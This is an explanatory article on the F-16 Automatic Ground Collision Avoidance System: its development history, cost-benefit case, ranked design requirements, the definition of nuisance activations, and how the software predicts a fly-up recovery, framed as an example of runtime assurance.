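# The F-16 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System and what it shows about runtime assurance

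## Why fighters hit the ground and how automatic recovery was developed

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that flies a fighter aircraft away from the ground when impact is imminent and the pilot has not acted. It rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up, then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed it over roughly three decades, mostly on the F-16, a single-engine fighter that usually carries one person. The Air Force began installing it on operational F-16s in autumn 2014.

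Auto GCAS addresses crashes in which an aircraft hits the ground with nothing wrong with it, which safety investigators call controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). The system also interests engineers who work on autonomous machines, because it shows that one way to use a controller nobody can fully verify is to leave it in charge and override it only to prevent a catastrophe.

### How a working aircraft hits the ground

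In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, the development team defines controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) to include any collision with terrain, water, trees or a man-made obstacle before the planned touchdown. "Controlled" means that the aircraft still responds to its controls, even if the pilot is looking elsewhere, mistaken about the aircraft's position, or unconscious. In *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, Wetsig lists the usual causes as fixation on a target, distraction, task saturation (more to do than one person can keep up with), spatial disorientation and fainting during hard manoeuvres.

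According to FlightGlobal's account of the Air Force mishap report, Captain George Houghton died in June 2009 while practising steep strafing attacks at night in an aircraft still fairly new to him. The report found that he fixated on the laser spot marking the target as the dive began.

Spatial disorientation is a false sense of the aircraft's attitude or height, which a pilot may not notice before impact. John Howard of the Air Force Flight Test Center and Ann Johnston of General Dynamics, the F-16's original builder, described two such deaths in a paper collected in General Dynamics' *AFTI/F-16 Automated Maneuvering Attack System Test Reports/Special Technologies and Outlook* (1986). During routine air combat training, both pilots lost track of altitude while looking behind the aircraft and hit the ground without knowing they were in danger. Howard and Johnston counted more than 50 disorientation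 mishaps in the preceding 15 years that had destroyed Air Force fighters and killed their crews.

Load factor, measured in g, is lift divided by weight. In a 9 g turn, everything in the cockpit weighs nine times as much as usual, including the pilot's blood. Blood drains from the brain and the pilot passes out, which aviators call G-induced loss of consciousness, or G-LOC. Howard and Johnston cited flight and centrifuge studies in which the incapacity lasted between 9 and 21 seconds, with 30 seconds as the outer limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student who fainted in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds.

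*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) attributes an estimated 26 percent of F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 deaths to CFIT. If both percentages describe the same years, a CFIT crash killed about 8.5 times as many people, on average, as an F-16 loss from any other cause. The likely reason is that a pilot whose engine fails usually knows it and can eject, while a pilot who does not see the ground coming has no reason to. For a shorter period, 1992 to 2004, *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 CFIT mishaps involving Air Force F-16s, with 24 deaths.

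Official sources conflict on the share of aircraft lost. Wetsig keeps the 75 percent figure for deaths but attributes roughly half of all F-16 losses to ground collisions. The conflicting loss figures may well have different denominators. Alongside the "half", Wetsig gives about 24 percent for mid-air collisions, which Air Force Magazine reports as a share of *operational* losses, a category that presumably excludes causes such as engine failure. The lower figure is also closer to the wider record. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) attributes 25 percent of all Air Force fighters destroyed over forty years to CFIT and ranks it first among causes of fighter deaths.

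The F/A-18 had the same problem. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 40 of them between 2006 and 2016, and Major Lippert counts 14 of those losses as either CFIT or mid-air collisions.

### Why warnings and training did not solve it

The Air Force repeatedly tried to prevent these crashes with warnings, with poor results. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different manual warning systems, which alert the pilot but do not fly the recovery. The accident rate per flying hour had not changed. The warnings may still have prevented some crashes if missions became riskier over the same period. In *Testing of an Automatic, Low Altitude, All Terrain Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Fergione, Weigelt and colleagues (1998) write that controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) became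 the leading cause of aircraft loss because of more low-altitude flying and heavier pilot workload.

Griffin and colleagues attribute the failure to timing. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it, understand it and start to pull up before it is too late to recover. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots loses nearly 480 feet every second, so a warning that allows two seconds for the pilot to react must sound almost a thousand feet above the point where recovery has to start. Fighter pilots regularly and deliberately fly within that thousand feet, on strafing runs for instance, so the warning sounds even when they are in control.

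In *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) identified the excess of needless warnings as the main limitation of the technology of the day, and observed that pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings or switched the equipment off. A designer could reduce the number of needless warnings by having the system warn later, but pilots would then have too little time to respond. No setting avoids this trade-off entirely as long as a human has to fly the recovery.

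An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a fixated or overloaded one may not take it in. Houghton did not react to three cockpit alerts or to a ground controller's urgent calls to pull up. The Arizona student's cockpit gave an altitude alert and then a command to pull up, while the instructor shouted over the radio three times.

The Air Force also considered whether inexperienced or out-of-practice pilots had most of the accidents, which better selection and more training could have addressed cheaply. Griffin and colleagues report that neither total nor recent flying experience influenced CFIT rates, and that additional training did not prove effective in preventing the crashes. They do not give the underlying numbers, and they were building the automatic alternative, so the finding deserves some caution. It is at least plausible given the causes of the crashes. Experience may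 well help a pilot manage a busy cockpit, but it does not help an unconscious pilot, and a pilot who has not recognised that they are disoriented has no cue to apply their training.

### The pilot, the monitor and the backup

Engineers now describe Auto GCAS as an example of *runtime assurance*, a design in which a trusted monitor checks an unverified controller and overrides it when necessary for safety. Hobbs and colleagues divide such a system into parts. The primary controller does the ordinary work and does not have to be proven always safe. The monitor tracks the machine's state and the primary controller's actions. The backup controller, which is much simpler and so easier to verify, takes over when the monitor finds that waiting longer would be unsafe. In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the primary controller. The monitor is the collision check, which compares the path of a recovery with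 the ground ahead. The backup controller is the fly-up, an automatic roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. Over Arizona, the pilot was no longer controlling the aircraft, the collision check found impact imminent, and the fly-up recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The monitor checks the aircraft's flight path and does not need to identify why the aircraft is about to crash, since fixation, disorientation and G-LOC all end in the same dangerous path. Hobbs and colleagues consider this independence from the inner workings of the primary controller an important quality of runtime assurance in general. In the mid-1980s, Howard and Johnston considered detecting unconsciousness directly, by analysing the pilot's brainwaves, shining infrared lasers at the eye or through the skull, or sensing that the pilot had let go of the stick after a hard manoeuvre. They rejected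 all of these methods. The sensors were unproven and would have needed elaborate redundancy to prevent accidental activation. Worse, a detector of unconsciousness would not have helped a disoriented pilot who was still awake.

### From a test aircraft to the halt, 1984–1998

Auto GCAS began as safety equipment for a different experiment. The Air Force, NASA and other partners used the Advanced Fighter Technology Integration F-16 (AFTI/F-16), a heavily modified research aircraft, to try out new flight controls. From 1984 the team was testing an attack system that steered the aircraft automatically through bombing runs and was meant to release weapons in 4 to 5 g turns as low as 200 feet above the ground. A small error at that height can kill the crew, so the engineers added an automatic pull-up.

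That first version relied on a radar altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly beneath it. Griffin and colleagues note that it could not detect anything in front of the aircraft. This was tolerable for an attack system built for a flat test environment, but an aircraft flying over mountains needs to detect the terrain ahead.

Between June 1985 and February 1986, Howard, Johnston and their colleagues designed a simpler system and put it into operation. The pilot typed in a minimum altitude above sea level, called the floor, and armed the system by hand. The flight control computers then calculated the height needed for a recovery at the current speed and dive angle. When the aircraft had only that much height left above the floor, it rolled level, pulled up at 5 g and held its altitude, because the pilot might be unconscious for another half minute. The designers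 chose 5 g partly because the earlier pull-up had already worked at 5 g in flight, and partly because a harder pull might aggravate the G-LOC.

Howard and Johnston wanted the Air Force to put this system into its fighters as soon as possible, and thought the work could start within months. The service took 28 years to field an automatic recovery on the F-16, partly because of the limits of the 1986 design. Its floor was measured from sea level, so it ignored hills and relied on the pilot to choose a safe altitude. That suited air combat training at medium and high altitude but was no use for very low flying. Howard and Johnston already knew that a stored terrain map would be better, but thought it was too large a development for their programme. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, data storage in the 1980s was also not good enough for operational aircraft to carry such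 a system.

In 1992, better data storage let the team working on the AFTI/F-16, a research aircraft, replace its radar altimeter with digital terrain data, a stored grid of ground heights. Using the aircraft's position and velocity from satellite navigation, the software could predict an impact with ground miles ahead, whichever way the aircraft was pointing. Skoog (2009) reports in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* that the system prevented the loss of the AFTI/F-16 itself in 1995.

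Mark Skoog, the NASA engineer who spent most of his career on the technology, also had to keep finding sponsors for it. Service to America Medals' *Mark Skoog*, a profile from an awards programme for federal employees, describes funding gaps, shifting support from the agencies involved, and one period when the money ran out and Skoog brought in Sweden. Sweden had reason to join because its air force routinely flew lower than the American one and, as The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* notes, had historically lost many aircraft and crews to CFIT.

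The joint programme started in 1997. *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 1998) lists the participants as AFRL, the Air Force Flight Test Center, NASA's Dryden centre and Lockheed Martin for the United States, and the defence procurement agency Försvarets Materielverk and the manufacturer Saab for Sweden. The partners intended the system for the F-16 and Saab's JAS 39 Gripen. In 1998 they moved it from the research aircraft to an F-16D representative of production models, which was the step that mattered for adoption. It worked well enough in flight to show that a fleet version was feasible.

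It was also too expensive, and the programme stopped. Flight Daily News listed the main components at the time as a data transfer unit, a data cartridge and the fly-up software. The first two are hardware, and Griffin and colleagues write that an ordinary F-16 would have needed prohibitively expensive avionics and flight control upgrades.

Shapiro gives a different explanation in *Point of Recovery*, writing that the system was fully functional in the early 1990s and that the Air Force halted the programme because of data about disorientation crashes that later proved inadequate. The chronology is loose, since the Swedish tests came after the early 1990s. But the two explanations are compatible. A buyer judges whether an upgrade is "prohibitively expensive" by its expected benefit, and an analysis that understated the number of preventable crashes would make that benefit look too small to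 justify the price.

### The business case

Between 2000 and 2005, the Air Force made significant upgrades to its F-16 fleet. Griffin and colleagues explain that engineers could then add Auto GCAS to the newer, digitally controlled F-16s without changing the hardware. This removed the largest expense. In 2003, AFRL also received a new estimate of the system's value.

The Air Force asked Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, to review the programme. Mapes told Shapiro that the study he inherited "did not have denominators and was not usable". It counted crashes but left out flying hours. A count alone cannot support a forecast, because a high number of deaths from one cause may only reflect a large and busy fleet. Mapes rechecked the mishap reports, obtained the flying hours and calculated rates. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted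 too slowly to miss the ground or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Less than a year later, he told a military safety conference in Florida that every dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save 65 dollars in airframe acquisition.

Griffin and colleagues name the quantities on which such a calculation depends: fleet size, annual flying hours, the CFIT rate and the years of service the aircraft have left. Adding the effectiveness of the system and the price of an aircraft gives the general form:

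*return = (crashes per flying hour × hours per aircraft per year × number of aircraft × years of service left × share of crashes prevented × value of an aircraft) ÷ cost of the system*

Every term in the numerator of the 65-to-1 figure is a forecast. The figure depends on pilots continuing to crash at something like the historical rate and on the system preventing most of those crashes. The second assumption had decent support. Skoog told Cragg (2009), in *Software proves effective in avoiding aircraft crashes*, that a 1998 evaluation against the F-16's accident history had found 98 percent of the mishaps preventable, and Doby later predicted that the system would prevent 90 percent of CFIT mishaps. The figure also depends on pilots leaving the system switched on and on the system causing no crashes of its own. It values aircraft at their purchase price, which is generous for an ageing fleet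 that the Air Force might not replace one for one. However, Mapes left the pilots' lives out of the 65 dollars and treated them as a further benefit.

Skoog's 2009 briefing gave a return of 23 to 1, about a third of Mapes's figure. The gap is hard to explain because neither Skoog nor Shapiro sets out the costs behind the ratio, but the published projections show that the benefits depend heavily on how many aircraft are included.

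| Source | Aircraft covered | Lives saved | Aircraft saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabara | Air Force F-16 | 10 | 14 | $530 million |
| Skoog | Air Force F-16, F-22 and F-35 | 62 | 81 | $3.7 billion |
| Skoog | the same types plus the F-18, Air Force and Navy | 247 | 283 | $12.7 billion |

The larger totals assumed that other fleets would adopt the system, which was not guaranteed. The F-22 programme, for example, later chose a simpler design with a preset altitude instead of the terrain map. The F-16 projection of 14 aircraft saved over the rest of the fleet's life looks cautious by comparison. At the pace Fabara reports for 1992 to 2004, the Air Force had 14 F-16 CFIT mishaps roughly every five and a half years, so the projection must assume fewer aircraft, fewer flying hours or a lower crash rate than before.

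So the 65 dollars is best read as one advocate's estimate under favourable assumptions, but the decision did not depend on it. Even if Skoog's lower ratio were ten times too high, the system would still return more than twice its cost. FlightGlobal's *Savings in aircraft losses swing the argument in favour of auto-GCAS* credits the prospect of saving aircraft with finally persuading a reluctant Pentagon.

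### From 2007 to the fleet

The Secretary of Defense also helped by demanding a 75 percent cut in military mishaps. Officials then found that CFIT and mid-air collisions were the leading causes of aviation accidents. In 2007 AFRL, NASA and the Pentagon's Defense Safety Oversight Council began the Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology programme, with Lockheed Martin as the industrial partner. The programme was meant to update the 1998 design, fit it to the F-16's current digital computers and prove it in flight. The engineers also divided the software into modules so that other aircraft types could reuse it. Skoog's 2009 briefing listed seven CFIT mishaps and five deaths that the system could have prevented since the project began.

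Pilots were the remaining obstacle. Sue Payton, a former assistant secretary of the Air Force, recalled in the Service to America Medals profile that they did not want to give up control of the aircraft and feared needless alerts. Their reluctance was reasonable after six warning systems that many of them had learned to ignore. Burns's team concluded that an automatic system would have to be "nuisance free" to succeed, and they designed it to act only when too little time remained for the pilot to recover unaided. An automatic system can wait that long because it does not have to allow for human reaction time, which largely removed the timing problem that had made the warnings ineffective.

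Even then, the programme's standing was so uncertain that in 2009 Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main fighter organisation, mistakenly told FlightGlobal that Auto GCAS had been shelved. Two months later the magazine corrected the story, reporting that the Air Force had approved funding to install the system after 2012 on F-16s from the Block 40 production series onward. The research programme finished its flights in 2010, and the 416th Flight Test Squadron at Edwards Air Force Base in California began testing the production version in the autumn of 2011. Operational testing ended in the summer of 2014.

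In September 2014 the Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on about 640 eligible F-16s. Older F-16s had to wait because their analog flight control computers contained no software to modify. Installation on the newer aircraft took time, and two more F-16 pilots died in CFIT crashes that year. Matthew LaCourse, a retired lieutenant colonel flying as a contractor, became disoriented during an intercept exercise and hit the Gulf of Mexico on 6 November. Captain William Dubois crashed on the approach to a base in the Middle East on 1 December. A pilot whom Auto GCAS saved over the Mediterranean around the turn of the year had known both men, and wrote to the AFRL team that introducing the system earlier might have prevented their deaths.

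## Ranking the requirements and defining an unwanted intervention

Auto GCAS exists to keep aircraft from hitting the ground, but its designers ranked that purpose last among their three top-level requirements. Griffin and colleagues give the order of precedence:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: the system must not prevent the pilot from carrying out the mission.
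3. Prevent collisions: the system must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

When two requirements conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority. If trying to prevent a collision might harm the aircraft or block the mission, the system goes inactive, leaving the pilot without automatic protection. The designers therefore accepted some crashes that a more assertive system might have prevented.

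Part of the reason is that fighters rarely need rescuing. Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force's whole F-16 fleet averaged fewer than three CFIT mishaps a year. During the rest of the fleet's flying, any intervention would have been a mistake. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) add a point about blame in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study of a similar system for light aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, sponsored the study, but it is not FAA policy. LeClair and his colleagues argue that failing to save an aircraft already about to crash is very different from endangering one that was safe. Citing the Boeing 737 MAX, they conclude that the makers of a safety system must examine how often it could cause crashes, as well as prove that it prevents them.

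The mission ranks ahead of protection, even though a death is far worse than a spoiled gunnery pass, because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off if it gets in their way. Some did so with the earlier warning equipment, and a system that is off protects nobody. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to an open-source version of the software, adds that needless fly-ups could distract or disorient a pilot who had been in full control. On this view, staying out of the pilot's way makes protection possible over the life of a fleet, even if it reduces protection in a particular dive.

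"Do no harm" cannot be a literal guarantee because, as LeClair and colleagues concede, every safety system of this kind has some chance of causing harm. The system could eliminate the risk from fly-ups only by never performing one. In practice, the ranking serves as a rule for cases of doubt. Engineers still need a numerical limit on tolerable harm, which civil regulators express as permitted failure rates.

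### How the ranking settles conflicts

When an aircraft is descending toward a ridge and the software cannot confirm its attitude readings, preventing the collision conflicts with doing no harm. The fly-up starts with a roll to wings level. If the attitude reading is wrong, that roll could leave the aircraft upside down when the pull begins, and the pull would steer it into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project uses unverified attitude data as its example of when the system should inhibit itself. Inhibiting the fly-up leaves the aircraft headed for the ridge, but the pilot may see the ridge and not need help.

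Preventing collisions conflicts with the mission during landing, because a system that always prevented ground contact would never let the aircraft land. A simple remedy is an interlock that disables the fly-up when the landing gear is down. LeClair and colleagues count crashes with the gear down among those that the system, by design, cannot prevent. Griffin and colleagues write that the flight-tested F-16 system could prevent all historic *gear-up* CFIT accidents. That claim doesn't cover a disoriented pilot who has already lowered the gear for landing.

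Avoiding harm and avoiding interference can also conflict, and the designers settled this in advance when they chose how hard the aircraft would pull up. In a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, a steady 9 g pull loses about 500 feet less than a steady 5 g pull, so it could begin up to a second later and leave the pilot more room to manoeuvre. But the 1986 designers recognised that a harder pull might aggravate G-LOC in a pilot who has already fainted. The 5 g fly-up gives a gentler recovery by intervening slightly earlier than the aircraft's performance requires.

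### Warranted, nuisance and erroneous activations

"Do not interfere" is hard to test without a definition of interference. LeClair and colleagues propose one by sorting activations into three classes.

An activation is *warranted* if it clears a real threat with very little time left, but before a manual recovery would demand excessive skill or load factor. The rescue of the unconscious student pilot over Arizona is a clear example.

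A *nuisance* activation happens when the system works as designed but activates unnecessarily or too early, for reasons an engineer could have predicted. For example, a pilot on a strafing run may intend to fire for another half second and then pull up. If the fly-up starts first, the pilot loses the pass, although the aircraft is safe.

An *erroneous* activation has no obvious cause or results from a fault, such as a wrong terrain map or a serious error in predicting the aircraft's path. If the map contained a hill that did not exist, the aircraft would pull up hard over flat ground. LeClair and colleagues rate a nuisance as a minor failure and an erroneous activation as a major one, which can become hazardous depending on the conditions. In clear daylight the pilot can see that there is no hill and cancel the recovery, but in cloud the pilot has to check other instruments first, because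 the recovery might be necessary.

These classes are defined by cause, so a witness cannot always tell them apart. A fly-up that begins two seconds early may come from a cautious margin the engineers chose, or from a prediction error that could be five seconds next time. Investigators need the recorded data to determine the cause, and therefore whether engineers should adjust a setting or look for a fault.

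LeClair and colleagues also say that an alert does not count as a nuisance if it could become hazardous unless the pilot steps in. This leaves a gap for cases such as an early fly-up that follows the design exactly but carries the aircraft toward a wingman flying above. The fly-up is too dangerous to be a nuisance, but it is not clearly erroneous either, because it involves no fault. The ranked requirements handle this case better, since the fly-up breaches "do no harm" whatever its cause.

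### Why the standard is a competent pilot

An Auto GCAS intervention is too early if it comes before the moment when a competent pilot would have pulled up. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes the F-16 system as manoeuvring only after that moment has passed.

This standard keeps pilots happy and also helps the system identify a pilot who will not pull up. The software tracks only the flight path, so it cannot distinguish an attentive pilot on a strafing run from an unconscious one on the same path until the attentive pilot pulls up. If the system intervened earlier, it would have to guess. If it waits until any competent pilot would have acted, the continuing dive is good evidence that this pilot will not.

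The comparison works only if the fly-up is about as forceful as the pilot's own recovery. LeClair and colleagues report that NASA studies and military experience both support using nearly the load factor a pilot would use. A gentler pull takes more height to turn the aircraft away from the ground, so it has to start sooner. In the same 45-degree, 400-knot dive, a steady 5 g pull loses about 1,000 feet and a steady 3 g pull about 1,900. At that rate of descent, the 3 g recovery must begin about two seconds earlier. A system using 3 g would therefore take over while a pilot planning a 5 g pull was still in control and had time to spare.

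Each additional g saves less height than the last, which is why 5 g is workable in an aircraft that can pull 9 g. *Time Safety Margin* (Gray, 2016), a handbook by the chief test pilot of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, compares recoveries from a vertical dive at a constant Mach number. Going from 2 g to 3 g saves about as much height as going from 3 g to 9 g. A 5 g fly-up therefore starts only slightly earlier than a pilot would have to start the most aggressive recovery, while a 2 g fly-up would start far too early for fighter flying.

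Light aircraft seem to be less demanding. LeClair and colleagues report low nuisance rates from 53 flights, although light-aircraft autopilots generally command less than 2 g, which ought to produce many nuisances. They suggest that a system able to choose among several escape paths may need a much lower load factor than engineers had thought. A slow aircraft can turn tightly, so it can often avoid a hill by going around it. The evidence is limited to 61 flying hours, and they warn that low flying in mountains remains especially hard for a system with little manoeuvring authority.

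### How many seconds is "imminent"?

Height is a poor measure of how close a crash is. Gray calculates that an aircraft descends 1,000 feet in about half a second in a vertical dive at twice the speed of sound, but takes about 20 seconds in a 10-degree dive at 150 knots. Time allows a fairer comparison. *Available reaction time* is the number of seconds left to begin a recovery that would clear the ground. When it reaches zero, even a perfectly flown recovery will only just clear the ground.

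The team testing ground collision avoidance on the F-16 in the mid-1990s devised this measure to judge the risk of its own flights. Gray developed a broader version, the *time safety margin*, after the test pilot David Cooley died in 2009 while trying to recover an F-22 from a very fast dive. It is the value that a test team plans before the flight, using the worst combination of speed, height and dive angle that the plan allows. Gray's handbook sets out the bands that the Air Force's test centre at Edwards adopted that year:

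| Time safety margin | Presumed risk | What the test team needs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds or more | Routine | An ordinarily qualified pilot |
| 4 to 8 seconds | Low | Extra training and planning, with a gradual build-up in flight |
| 2.5 to 4 seconds | Medium | Simulator rehearsal and a second source for the call to recover |
| 1.5 to 2.5 seconds | High | A further backup for the decision to recover |
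| Below 1.5 seconds | High | A fully tested automatic recovery system |

Air Force Materiel Command, which oversees the service's flight testing, later replaced the bottom band with "Not Authorized", so a test team now needs a waiver to go below 1.5 seconds.

The numbers are less scientific than they look. Gray took the boundaries at 4, 2.5 and 1.5 seconds from the F-16 ground collision tests, and chose 8 seconds after looking at several training programmes. The risk labels came from human reaction times and the judgement of Gray and the reviewers, with no statistical analysis. LeClair and colleagues also say the probabilities attached to the bands are "by no means validated statistically".

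Gray also tried to reconcile the bands with the test centre's own definitions of risk, which put high risk at a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the ground and medium risk at one in a million or more. The calculation assumed that actual margins follow a bell curve and that one attempt in fifty is worse than the planned worst case. Under those assumptions, a dive at the 4-second boundary had a typical margin of 6.9 seconds, while the supposedly riskier dive at the 2.5-second boundary had 7.1, which suggests that the labels do not correspond to the probabilities in any simple way. Demsher (2025), in *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook*, still accepts the time safety margin as a measure of risk at Edwards, but tells reviewers to examine the assumptions behind the number and not rely on it alone.

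These bands grade the danger of relying on a pilot to recover from a planned test dive. To decide when Auto GCAS should act, the developers instead needed to know how long pilots were willing to wait.

### Finding the nuisance threshold

In the trials described in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), pilots flew toward terrain in a range of conditions and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated how anxious they had been at that moment, which let the researchers identify runs where the pilot had recovered sooner or later than intended. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, the developers worked out their nuisance criteria using the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which lets a disoriented pilot start an automatic recovery by hand.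 It would have suited the purpose well, because the pilot chose the moment and the computer flew the manoeuvre.

The trials gave the designers a window in which an automatic recovery has to begin, which Lyons and colleagues call the *nuisance budget*. It opens when pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature and closes when the aircraft's best recovery would just clear the ground. The pilots' judgements followed two principles, which engineers now summarise as "aggressive and timely". The recovery had to use a large part of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability, and it had to start late enough not to annoy the pilot but early enough to work. Lyons and colleagues report that one equation approximated the timing for all aircraft, because the "aggressive" requirement already accounted for differences in performance.

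They do not give the equation or the threshold in seconds, but Gray's small check of the time bands narrows the range for fighters. Gray had qualified fighter pilots fly standard weapons deliveries in a T-38, a jet trainer. A margin of 4 seconds made all of them uncomfortable, and none went below 3 seconds without recovering early. An automatic recovery at 4 seconds would therefore have interrupted some pilots who were uneasy but still willing to continue.

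Evidence from strafing suggests a lower figure. Gray puts the margin for low-angle strafing runs between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, and below 1.5 for the most extreme ones. Peterson, the flight dynamics lead for the production tests, told Fabara that the designers meant Auto GCAS not to interfere with strafing or low-level flight. If they succeeded, the F-16 threshold must be below 2.5 seconds for at least some manoeuvres, and probably near or below 1.5. This is only a rough inference, because Gray's margins are based on the pilot's planned recovery, while Auto GCAS bases its timing on its own 5 g fly-up.

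No single time margin would suit every pilot or mission. Based on limited flight observations, LeClair and colleagues consider activation with 4 to 10 seconds left acceptable for an unaware, disoriented civilian pilot. The same timing would make the system unusable on a gunnery range. Lyons and colleagues found that even fighter pilots need a larger margin to be comfortable in turbulence, in poor visibility or when the aircraft's attitude is changing rapidly. Hobbs and Li conclude that designers should be able to adjust such settings, since an activation that is a nuisance on one mission may be acceptable on another.

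### A mathematical definition

Pilot trials are expensive, and a researcher working in simulation needs a criterion that a computer can check. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, use a formal definition from an earlier paper that turns "timely and aggressive" into two conditions. In words, they are:

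*smallest vertical distance between the aircraft and the mapped ground during the recovery = a chosen buffer*

*at least one control input = its upper or lower limit, from the start of the recovery until the closest approach*

The distance condition makes the recovery timely. The system acted too soon if the aircraft clears the ground by more than the buffer, and too late if it clears by less. The control condition, which applies to commands such as pitch rate or load factor, makes the recovery aggressive. Without it, a designer could meet the distance condition with a long, gentle pull that began many seconds before a pilot would have reacted.

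Together, the conditions describe a last-moment recovery at full effort, and they let researchers compare designs without a pilot in the loop. Altunkaya and Özkol's design does not need to predict the whole recovery path. It avoided the ground in 849 of the 850 simulated dives they ran, and they report no nuisance activations.

The strength of that second result depends on two values in the definition that the designer chooses, the maximum allowable control input and the buffer. A system limited to 2 g could satisfy both conditions, even though in the 45-degree dive described above it would have to start its recovery more than five seconds earlier than a 5 g system. Similarly, with a 1,000-foot buffer, a very early fly-up could count as nuisance-free. To rule out such cases, someone has to choose both values by asking what pilots would do, which requires the trials that the mathematics seemed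 to replace.

The definition is also stricter than pilots are, because it requires the clearance to equal the buffer exactly. A recovery that clears the ground by ten feet more than the buffer counts as a nuisance, even though no pilot would notice the difference. The nuisance budget is more realistic because it allows a range of acceptable moments to intervene.

Most seriously, the definition does not account for faults. Its distance condition measures clearance above the digital terrain data, which may differ from the real ground. If the map contained a hill that did not exist, a system could wait until the last moment, pull up at full strength and clear the nonexistent summit by exactly the buffer. That fly-up would count as nuisance-free under the definition, even though the system had activated in error over flat ground.

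## Predicting the recovery and deciding when to act

Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, reports that pilot trials at Edwards between January and October 1997 put the boundary for the F-16's nuisance budget at 1.5 seconds of available reaction time. The software therefore has to track, throughout a flight, how close the aircraft is to the last point at which a fly-up would still work.

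The software has to predict a recovery manoeuvre before it starts, using only a map for information about the ground. The aircraft keeps moving while the computer works, so the F-16 system repeats the whole calculation 12 times a second.

### One computing cycle

Each cycle starts with the aircraft's position, speed and attitude. These come from satellite navigation combined with an inertial system, which tracks motion using accelerometers and gyroscopes. Neither emits signals. Suplisson explains that the designers avoided mapping the terrain with radar because its emissions could reveal a fighter to an enemy. The terrain heights come from the digital map instead. Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilot loads this map before take-off.

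From this starting state, the software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a fly-up began immediately. At 90 degrees of bank or less, the autopilot starts to roll and pull at the same time. Beyond 90 degrees, the wings' lift points partly downward and pulling would steepen the dive, so the autopilot rolls the aircraft back through 90 degrees before it starts to pull. A slow F-16 cannot generate 5 g, so the software accounts for this limit and offers protection with as little as 2 g available.

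The software then works out what ground lies ahead. Griffin and colleagues describe how it considers only a selected area of the map. In straight flight, the area is a fan that widens ahead of the aircraft. In a turn, the fan becomes lopsided and extends into the turn. In a steep dive, the area is an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. The software divides the area into strips running across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, producing a two-dimensional profile of terrain height against distance.

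Comparing a path with a silhouette is much quicker than comparing it with a three-dimensional landscape. The simplification is also conservative, because it treats a peak near the edge of the fan as if it were directly ahead of the aircraft.

In the last step, the software lays the predicted path over the profile and requests a fly-up if they touch anywhere. The whole cycle looks like this:

```
12 times a second:
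    state   = position, speed, attitude
    escape  = predicted path of a fly-up begun now
              (roll to wings level, pull 5 g or what is available)

    if in a steep dive:   area = octagon
    else if turning:      area = fan extended into the turn
    else:                 area = symmetrical fan

    profile = highest map point in each strip of area

    if escape touches (profile + buffer) at any distance:
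        request fly-up
```

The buffer is extra height that covers errors in the map and the prediction.

### Testing the escape instead of the present path

The software checks whether a fly-up will soon be too late to avoid the ground, not whether the aircraft will hit the ground on its present path. It uses the present path only as the starting point of the fly-up.

During a strafing run, the aircraft points at the ground for the whole dive, so a system that projected its present motion forward would predict a crash from the beginning. But Auto GCAS does nothing as long as a 5 g pull-up would still clear the ground. Suplisson classes the ground proximity warning systems on airliners as projecting present motion, and the newer ones can give a caution about 60 seconds before impact. Such an early caution works for airliners because they have no reason to fly toward terrain for that long.

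The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction, when the present path is safe but the escape would fail. Suppose a pilot is following a curved valley. The turn keeps the aircraft clear of the sides, but a fly-up would level the wings and send it straight ahead, toward a valley wall that may be too high to clear. Auto GCAS would have to intervene while a fly-up could still clear the wall, and the pilot would have good reason to call the intervention a nuisance.

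Because the software tests the escape maneuver, it does not have to predict what the pilot will do. If a fly-up would work now and would still work a twelfth of a second from now, the pilot can safely do anything in between. The system needs to act only at the last check before the fly-up would fail. This reasoning holds only if the aircraft is recoverable when the checking begins, the predictions are accurate, and the aircraft's state does not change too much between checks.

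### How much height a pull-up takes

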